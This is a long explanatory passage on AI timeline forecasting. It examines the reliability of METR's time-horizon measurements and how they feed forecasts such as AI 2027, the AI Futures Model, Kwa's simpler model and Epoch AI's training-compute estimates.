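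One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the published tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other tasks that, like the RE-Bench problems, involve improving a program's performance. Barry suspects that the high scores are genuine and that the drop reflects the noise in a result based on so few long tasks.

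Most of his alternatives lower the newest 50% horizons but generally keep them within METR's published ranges, which are already very wide. Lee gives the range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. He says the upper end is hard to determine because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limits, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones available. By February 2026, METR was calling the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and in May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

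### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, Shashwat Goel pointed out in the forum post *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where most of that year's leading models had their horizons. Solving one more of those 14 tasks raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The Decoder directed readers to his critique but wrongly wrote that the whole test "only covers 14 samples", when it has more than 150 other tasks.

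The following month, Kwa responded to this kind of criticism in a note that did not name Goel. He agreed that readers often overstate the precision of individual horizons and that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. But he thought a small number of good tasks was enough to find the long-run trend, which was METR's main aim. METR's curve also uses the shorter and longer tasks, so the 14 tasks never determined a horizon alone.

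Kwa's defence works better for the long trend than for comparisons between successive models. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, and whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the slope. Kwa wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best one. But determining whether progress sped up in a particular six months requires something close to that precision.

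### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error in METR's data can affect a forecast through the level (how long the best horizon is now) or the slope (how fast it grows). If the correct horizons were all 20% lower than the reported ones, the doubling time would stay the same, and the forecast date would move later by the time needed to make up the difference. That is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings, or about 1.3 months at four months per doubling.

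The same calculation converts the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 into dates:

| 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Value | Shift in the forecast at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Published, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | none |
| 20% lower | 9 h 35 min | 1.3 months later |
| Barry's correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3 months later |
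| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months later |
| Top of METR's range | 66 h | 9.8 months earlier |

Most of these shifts are small compared with the disagreements among forecasters, but the doubling time matters much more. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of 2,000 hours, about one working year, requires a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. That takes 1.8 years at 89 days per doubling, 2.6 years at 131 days and 4.0 years at 196 days. Counting from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2027, autumn 2028 or early 2030. All three doubling times come from METR's version 1.1 announcement and differ only in the year the trend line begins.

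An error that affects recent models but not old ones is harder to assess, because it changes both the level and the slope of the trend. Suppose a forecaster draws a line through two models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, and a model from a year later with a horizon of 15 hours. The horizon has doubled 3.9 times in 12 months, or once every 3.1 months, and at that rate it reaches 2,000 hours about 21.7 months after the newer model. If METR then cuts the newer model's horizon by 20%, to 12 hours, the doubling time rises to 3.3 months and the wait to 24.7 months. About one month of that three-month delay comes from the lower starting point, and the rest comes from the slower growth.

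A trend line fitted to more models over a longer period would shift less. This is why Kwa is not very worried about errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. A 10,000-fold range of task lengths contains about 13 doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shortest ones right, it has counted one doubling too many, and the true doubling time is about 8% longer than the measured one.

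But the same mistake could badly distort the recent trend. The measured horizon doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were about a year apart. If one of those doublings is due to overestimated task lengths, the real doubling time is 4.6 months instead of 3.3, an objection Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have no human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

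Witkin similarly complains that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. If those people were slow by the same factor on every task, the bias would shift forecast dates by a few months but not change the doubling time. The bias would matter more if they were especially slow on long tasks, and METR has too few measured times for those tasks to rule this out.

### Whether task length measures difficulty

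All these calculations assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their October 2026 reanalysis of the version 1.1 data by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the curve was roughly straight outside that range.

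The reanalysis tested whether the bend was more than noise by repeatedly fitting its two statistical models to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. Both models scored better than an improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so the reanalysis hardly changes the starting point of a forecast made in 2026.

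They also found that repeated attempts contain less information than METR's formula assumes. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Running a model eight times on the same task is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on more tasks.

One of their results unexpectedly supports METR's chart. Their second model also estimates each AI's overall ability without converting it into hours. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical, and they matched more closely than METR's horizons matched the corrected horizons. METR may have measured general ability at software tasks quite accurately but converted it into a slightly wrong number of minutes.

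This matters for forecasts with a threshold in hours. AI ability could be rising steadily even if nobody knows how much more ability a one-year task requires than a one-day task. METR's old suite ended at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay linear beyond that. If difficulty levels off for longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from weeks to months with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving at the same pace. Anyone who projects METR's trend to a working year has to assume the relation stays linear, even with a better estimate of the current doubling time.

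Outside METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans is sometimes a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on questions about videos. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and an AI's success rate, although higher prices should usually mean more hours of work. Horizons also vary between fields. METR's follow-up work found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. METR found that growth rates differed less between fields than the horizons themselves.

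### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published their results for the longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier measurements well. An increase from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, would be 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

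A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth per year. That rate is in the title of the January forum post whose writer expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had evidently not begun by November, but it could still come by the end of 2027.

Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months is an acceleration depends on the comparison. METR's original figure, from March 2025, was seven months, so by that comparison the pace has nearly doubled. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would make the new figure only a slight speed-up. Compared with the 89 days, or 2.9 months, that METR calculated in January for models released since 2024, progress has slowed. METR used different tasks and models each time, so none of these comparisons reliably shows whether AI progress sped up.

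The longer tasks solve the most urgent problem with version 1.1, which was that the best models could complete nearly all of its tasks. But an error in the longer tasks' estimated lengths would mostly affect the newest models' time horizons, so it could change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI. METR's employees scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

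A plausible reason for the gap is that developers can use reinforcement learning on any task whose answer a program can check, and METR's older tasks were all of this kind. Kwa had warned in January that any task a program can grade could also be used for training, so a test made of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on real work. METR had seen signs of this in an earlier study, where AI agents' results dropped substantially when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

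The week-long horizon therefore covers only part of what automating AI research requires. Researchers also decide which experiments are worth running, and in November the models were still poor at a similar task. The two judgement tasks do not yet provide a trend, so forecasters cannot tell from them whether the gap will take one year or ten to close. Two weeks earlier, METR had examined AI's effect on research more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

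## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions and much of its code, and it has revised its forecasts several times since METR's first chart appeared. Readers can therefore trace how METR's numbers enter a forecast and how far they determine the date. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the project's early explanation of how it uses time horizons, denies that the project merely extends lines on graphs, but adds that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

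The year in AI 2027's title came from Kokotajlo's forecast rather than METR's data. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for broadly superhuman AI when the team began writing in early 2024, a year before METR published its chart. Kokotajlo thought AI mainly lacked training on long tasks. His median had slipped later by publication, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team finished its timelines supplement late in the project, mainly to explain its reasoning. METR's data had more influence on Lifland, whose median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 over the year in which METR's trend appeared and he built a model on it.

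### The two methods of April 2025

The supplement forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways.

Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon method projects when METR's 80% horizon will reach a threshold. They added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortened the remaining time to account for AI speeding up AI research. Both medians fell in 2027, but Lifland's 80% interval extended to 2039 and Jurkovic's to 2033. METR supplied the starting horizon and all the trends they considered when choosing a doubling time: seven months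 since 2019, three and a half since 2024, and two and a half on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They also based their cost and speed adjustment partly on METR's data on how cheaply and quickly AI completed its tasks.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland preferred, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI of the time scored about 0.6. The supplement treats a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, as mastery of the benchmark. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record AI scores reaches 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates.

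| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 months | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

This method also depends on METR. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the first gap from METR's doubling time. They estimated the gap for large codebases from the amount of code in METR's tasks, and the gap for missing feedback partly from AI results on RE-Bench. Agreement between the two methods would therefore be weak evidence that METR's measurements were right.

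The forecasters disagreed most where they had the least data. FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate for longer tasks, but its medians for the other gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch endorsed the method and its use of METR's growth trend in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, yet its median was January 2032, while Jurkovic's median from the same method was 2027.

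Changes to the model also moved the dates without any new measurements. In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, which moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 under one and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the other. The largest change accounted for diminishing returns, because the same effort produces less progress once researchers have found the easy improvements. The supplement now also notes a programming mistake. In the example given, AI should have sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code produced 3.06. The mistake made the median about nine months too early.

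### titotal's critique

In the long, detailed post *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the supplement's code and objected most to its accelerating curve.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is:

t = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

t stays below T/α however large n is. On the supplement's version of the curve, this limit is 45 months. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

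Lowering the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. If every doubling took 4.5 months, these would delay the forecast by more than 13 years. On the accelerating curve, they delay reaching Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

By the same arithmetic, if the true starting horizon were half of METR's published one, which is a realistic error, the forecast date would be 4.5 months later with a constant doubling time but only 1.6 months later with the accelerating curve. Assuming acceleration therefore makes a forecast less sensitive to errors in the starting horizon, but not to errors in the doubling time, which change the whole wait proportionally on either curve.

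The supplement gave no uncertainty range for α and little reason for choosing 10%. titotal also found that the "exponential" version was not really exponential, because the code separately assumed that AI would speed up research. Projected backwards in time by titotal, that assumption implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated the speedup in algorithmic progress at 3–30%.

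The simulation used ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had each entered for when AI would master RE-Bench, not the RE-Bench curve itself. Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's 80% range. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed their estimates.

To show how little the data restricted the date, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with METR's data and a plausible story, without endorsing any of them:

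| Assumed growth of the time horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's constant doubling time since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
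| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later measurements have narrowed the choice of curve somewhat. In November 2026 the best models' 50% time horizon was about a working week. Jurkovic's threshold is an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, so both curves that reach it in mid-2026 were wrong. Progress has so far been faster than METR's trend since 2019 predicts. But the remaining curves still range from reaching the threshold in mid-2027 to never reaching it.

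Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, including that a graph the team had shared widely did not show a typical run of its model, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He did not accept that a model should leave out important factors for lack of data. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, which is a reason to expect acceleration eventually even if past data don't show it. He also defended guessing the top RE-Bench score. titotal's unrestricted fit had AI levelling off at about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility.

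The reply is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but it does not make the forecast more empirical. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer to the supplement saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". METR's measurements therefore support the forecast less than the forecast's graphs suggest, and flaws in those measurements also affect it less.

### The AI Futures Model

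In December 2025 the group replaced the two methods with a single, much larger model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains, METR's trend is still central to predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, but the model no longer extrapolates the trend over calendar time.

The AI Futures Model first converts the dates on METR's chart into effective compute, then extends the trend until the time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. This gives the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at that level of effective compute, and it adjusts the curve to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. Finally, it simulates AI research year by year. Automation adds to the supply of coding labour, labour and computing power together produce better algorithms,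 and better algorithms raise effective compute. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required amount.

A hypothetical example shows why the conversion matters. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, the time horizon doubles every six months, and the Automated Coder is 12 doublings away. Reaching it would then require a million times today's effective compute, which would take six years at the present rate, or longer if companies can't keep expanding their investment and staff as quickly. If each doubling instead takes 10% fewer powers of ten of effective compute than the one before, the requirement falls to about 4,000 times today's level, which would take 3.6 years at the present rate.

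Brendan Halstead, one of the model's creators, wrote in a comment below the post that the model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute requirement. Forecasters could set it in other ways, such as by comparison with the brain, and he would have liked to do so if there had been time.

The requirement depends heavily on two judgements: the threshold and how quickly the doublings get easier. Kokotajlo set the threshold at an 80% horizon of three years and Lifland set it at roughly 130 years, a difference of more than five doublings. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that the rate at which doublings get easier could by itself move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to pin this rate down.

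Lifland described in the AXRP interview how he chose the parameter's value. He estimated how hard it would be to get from one task length to another, without looking at what his estimates implied for the parameter, and then found the value that fitted them best. He also gave a little weight to matching past data. But his belief that growth will eventually accelerate hardly depends on those data, because he expects AI to surpass people at tasks of every length some day, which would make its time horizon infinite. When the interviewer asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put that moment in 2045, Lifland called the problem unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend and how to extend it.

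Kokotajlo tested the same choice with his own settings. Replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the exponential trend gave 2030. So the measured doubling time can still matter a lot, especially to forecasters who reject acceleration, but they have to decide whether the recent pace or the longer trend is the better guide.

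The group's comparison of its old and new models is perhaps the clearest evidence of how much judgement and data each affect the forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the date of a superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from modelling a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and revised parameters each added another year. Only 0.6 years of the total came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old settings had predicted. The rest came from rethinking the model and its assumptions.

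### From a revised dataset to a new date

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After switching to METR's version 1.1, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

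The update does not divide the shift among these causes, but a rough estimate is possible. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time by 27%. In January 2026, his date of late 2029 was nearly four years away, so shortening the whole wait in proportion would move it about a year earlier. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at a constant four months each, and less if doublings accelerate. By this estimate, the doubling time accounts for at least about two thirds of the shift, and the threshold for most of the rest.

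Lifland's forecast supports this reading. The update mentions no change to his threshold, yet his median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's. His date had been later, so a smaller percentage cut in the doubling time was enough to move it that far.

The part due to the doubling time partly reflects a change in METR's tasks, not only new evidence about AI. When METR changed its tasks, its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3. These values are close to the group's old and new estimates, but the update does not specify which trend line the forecasters used. If they followed this one, the new tasks alone could have brought Kokotajlo's date forward by about nine months. That is a plausible upper figure rather than a measured effect, because newly tested models had given the forecasters a separate reason to expect rapid progress.

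### Grading AI 2027 with the same data

Another reason the group gave for its earlier dates was that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if the world kept moving at 65% of the pace in AI 2027. Some of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo used to calculate that percentage come from the data behind the original forecast.

| Measure | Result | Connection with the original forecast |
|---|---|---|
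| 80% time horizon | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times that of the mistaken graph | METR's data were the main input |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best score 74.5% in mid-2025, against 85% predicted | METR's trend on this benchmark helped set the doubling time |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted | Not an input to the supplement's two methods |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in October 2025, four months late | Not an input to the two methods |
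| Speedup of AI research | Behind | The group's own estimates, then and now |
| Largest training run | Probably no large increase since February 2025 | The group's own, very uncertain estimate |

The time-horizon grade can show that METR's trend continued, but it can't reveal a flaw in how METR measures. If METR has overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, both the forecast and the later results contain that error. Revenue and valuation would not contain it, but neither directly measures how much coding AI can do without people.

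Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the speedup of AI research as behind AI 2027's prediction, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speedup. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start. Second Thoughts objects that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speedup was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted.

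The total also depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions gives 75% and the median gives 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives 58–66%. When they converted the pace into dates, they used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in computing power. Treating the grading as a separate argument for the group's forecast would therefore count both METR's data and parts of the model twice.

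### Forecasting without time horizons

Kwa's simpler model of February 2026 removes time horizons altogether. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and estimates when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research. Its two equations are:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is how fast it improves, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does 90% of tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α, ζ and β determine how much labour and computing power contribute and how quickly improvements become harder to find.

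In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The speed of automation, v, determines how much more effective compute is needed to automate more tasks.

A simplified calculation comes close to the 2032 median of Kwa's simulation. He assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At the midpoints of his ranges, AI could already do 37.5% of the work in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The simulation also assumes that automation speeds up software progress and that computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

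The speed of automation, v, is largely a guess. Changing only v from one end of Kwa's range to the other moves the date in this calculation from early 2029 to mid-2034. Kwa took his parameter ranges from other timeline models and from asking around, spent about 15 hours on the project, and wrote that he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

An error in METR's task lengths would not directly affect this forecast, so its broad agreement with the AI Futures Model is some evidence that the group's dates do not depend entirely on time horizons. But the two models are far from independent. Kwa works at METR and based his equations on the AI Futures Model. His figures for computing power match Epoch AI's estimates for the next few years, and both models predict automation from effective compute. If effective compute is a poor predictor of which research tasks AI can do, both will be wrong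 for the same reason.

The AI Futures Project also wanted a replacement for time horizons, and Kokotajlo had already said he would prefer coding uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added coding uplift and revenue as alternative ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. They acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, including that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They considered the uplift threshold less uncertain, and the uplift forecast less dependent on the shape of the curve.

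They explain the idea with a three-parameter model. It takes the uplift that programmers get from AI, subtracts one so that an uplift of 1, meaning no speedup, counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

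Most of the evidence for these estimates comes from sources other than time horizons, but it is weak. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026, employees reported an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. This implies that the portion of uplift above 1 doubled about every two months.

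Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term ECI trend for Anthropic's models, so Lifland and colleagues corrected the doubling time to about 3.5 months. With Kokotajlo's other values, this correction alone moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from spring to late 2027. Kokotajlo finally chose five months, partly because of the opinions of Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and this moves the forecast to 2028.

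The full model also still uses effective compute with the new methods, because uplift and revenue replace time horizons only in setting how much of it an Automated Coder needs. According to the AI Futures Project, the model still accounts for changes in the growth of effective compute as AI automates research and as trends in human labour and computing power change. Like the group's earlier revenue extrapolation, the revenue method may also bring in more data from Epoch.

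All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is useful evidence that the requirement for the Automated Coder based on METR's time horizons was not wildly unrepresentative. It is much weaker evidence that the dates are right, because the same three people chose the settings and the same model turned each requirement into a forecast.

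The forecasters still disagreed considerably. In August, before the AI Futures Project's November update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. But if effective compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three forecasts will tend to be too early, whether they start from time horizons, uplift or revenue.

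## Models built on Epoch AI's training-compute data

Some forecasters base their forecasts on computing power instead of tests of what AI can do. They estimate how many operations it would take to train an AI that reaches some milestone, then project when a developer will be able to afford that many. Epoch AI's database is the main public record of how many operations it took to train past models. The best-known forecasts of this kind since 2023 use Epoch's estimates, and Epoch made two of those forecasts itself.

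### How Epoch estimates training compute

If a developer publishes a figure, Epoch records it. If not, Epoch usually calculates one in either of two ways, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes. One is to count the arithmetic. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. This gives a simple formula:

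training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation (the fraction of that peak they reach). Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. Epoch prefers the first method when it has enough information, since it often has to guess the utilisation.

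The two ways of estimating training compute give similar results for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the parameters and the tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which peak at about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates, both from Epoch AI's *Records*, differ by 9%. Assuming 30% or 50% utilisation would change the second estimate to 5.8 × 10²³ or 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

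Epoch labels this entry "Confident", meaning it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of three of the recorded one. The factor is ten for "Likely" entries and about 31 for "Speculative" ones. The estimate for Llama 2-70B is probably much more accurate than its label requires, but few of the models that matter most to forecasters are as well documented.

### Disclosed and inferred figures

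Only 1,429 of the database's 3,731 models have a figure for training compute. The gaps matter most among the largest models. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch calculated six others fairly precisely from the model's parameter count and amount of training data, and two, for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, from training time, hardware and the company's statements. It rates the remaining 24 as low-precision or speculative. Eight of those, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, and Epoch listed them because their performance and their developers' resources suggested that they probably exceeded the threshold.

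Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, relies on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. It also affects other entries, such as the one for Inflection-2.5, whose developers said they had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but this is less than the reported figure for the older and weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch entered 10²⁵ instead. If the 40% is right and Inflection-2.5 used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵.

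Epoch estimated the training compute of several closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models with known compute, and found the compute that matched the closed model's score on that curve. It then took the median across benchmarks as its estimate. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high.

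Epoch produced these entries by assuming a relationship between capability and compute, so they can mislead anyone studying that relationship, and Epoch advises researchers to exclude them from such analyses. They can also hide algorithmic progress. The method assumes that a closed model is about as efficient as the models it is compared with, so if the developer had found better training methods, Epoch would overestimate the compute used and the data would not show the improvement. Epoch avoided the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also avoided it for reasoning models such as o1, because they use extra compute when they answer.

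The list contains no models from 2026. Epoch AI's overview of its data still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026.

More is known about the leading developers' total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, at 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. These totals don't show how much compute any one model took to train, because OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

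### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Two other figures in its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, fit this estimate well. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together would give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. The match is only approximate because the figures cover different periods.

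Growth in training compute may slow for two reasons. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, so the largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. Epoch AI also calculates that frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would make little economic sense. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

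The models that use the most compute are not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had found better uses for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut the compute for initial training tenfold without losing performance.

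Epoch expected this to be temporary because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon take up most of the budget. But a forecaster who applied the fivefold trend to the best models of 2023–25 would have greatly overestimated their training compute, and therefore underestimated how much algorithmic progress contributed to their performance.

### From the human brain to GATE

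Forecasters compared computers with the brain long before Epoch existed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the brain's processing speed, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

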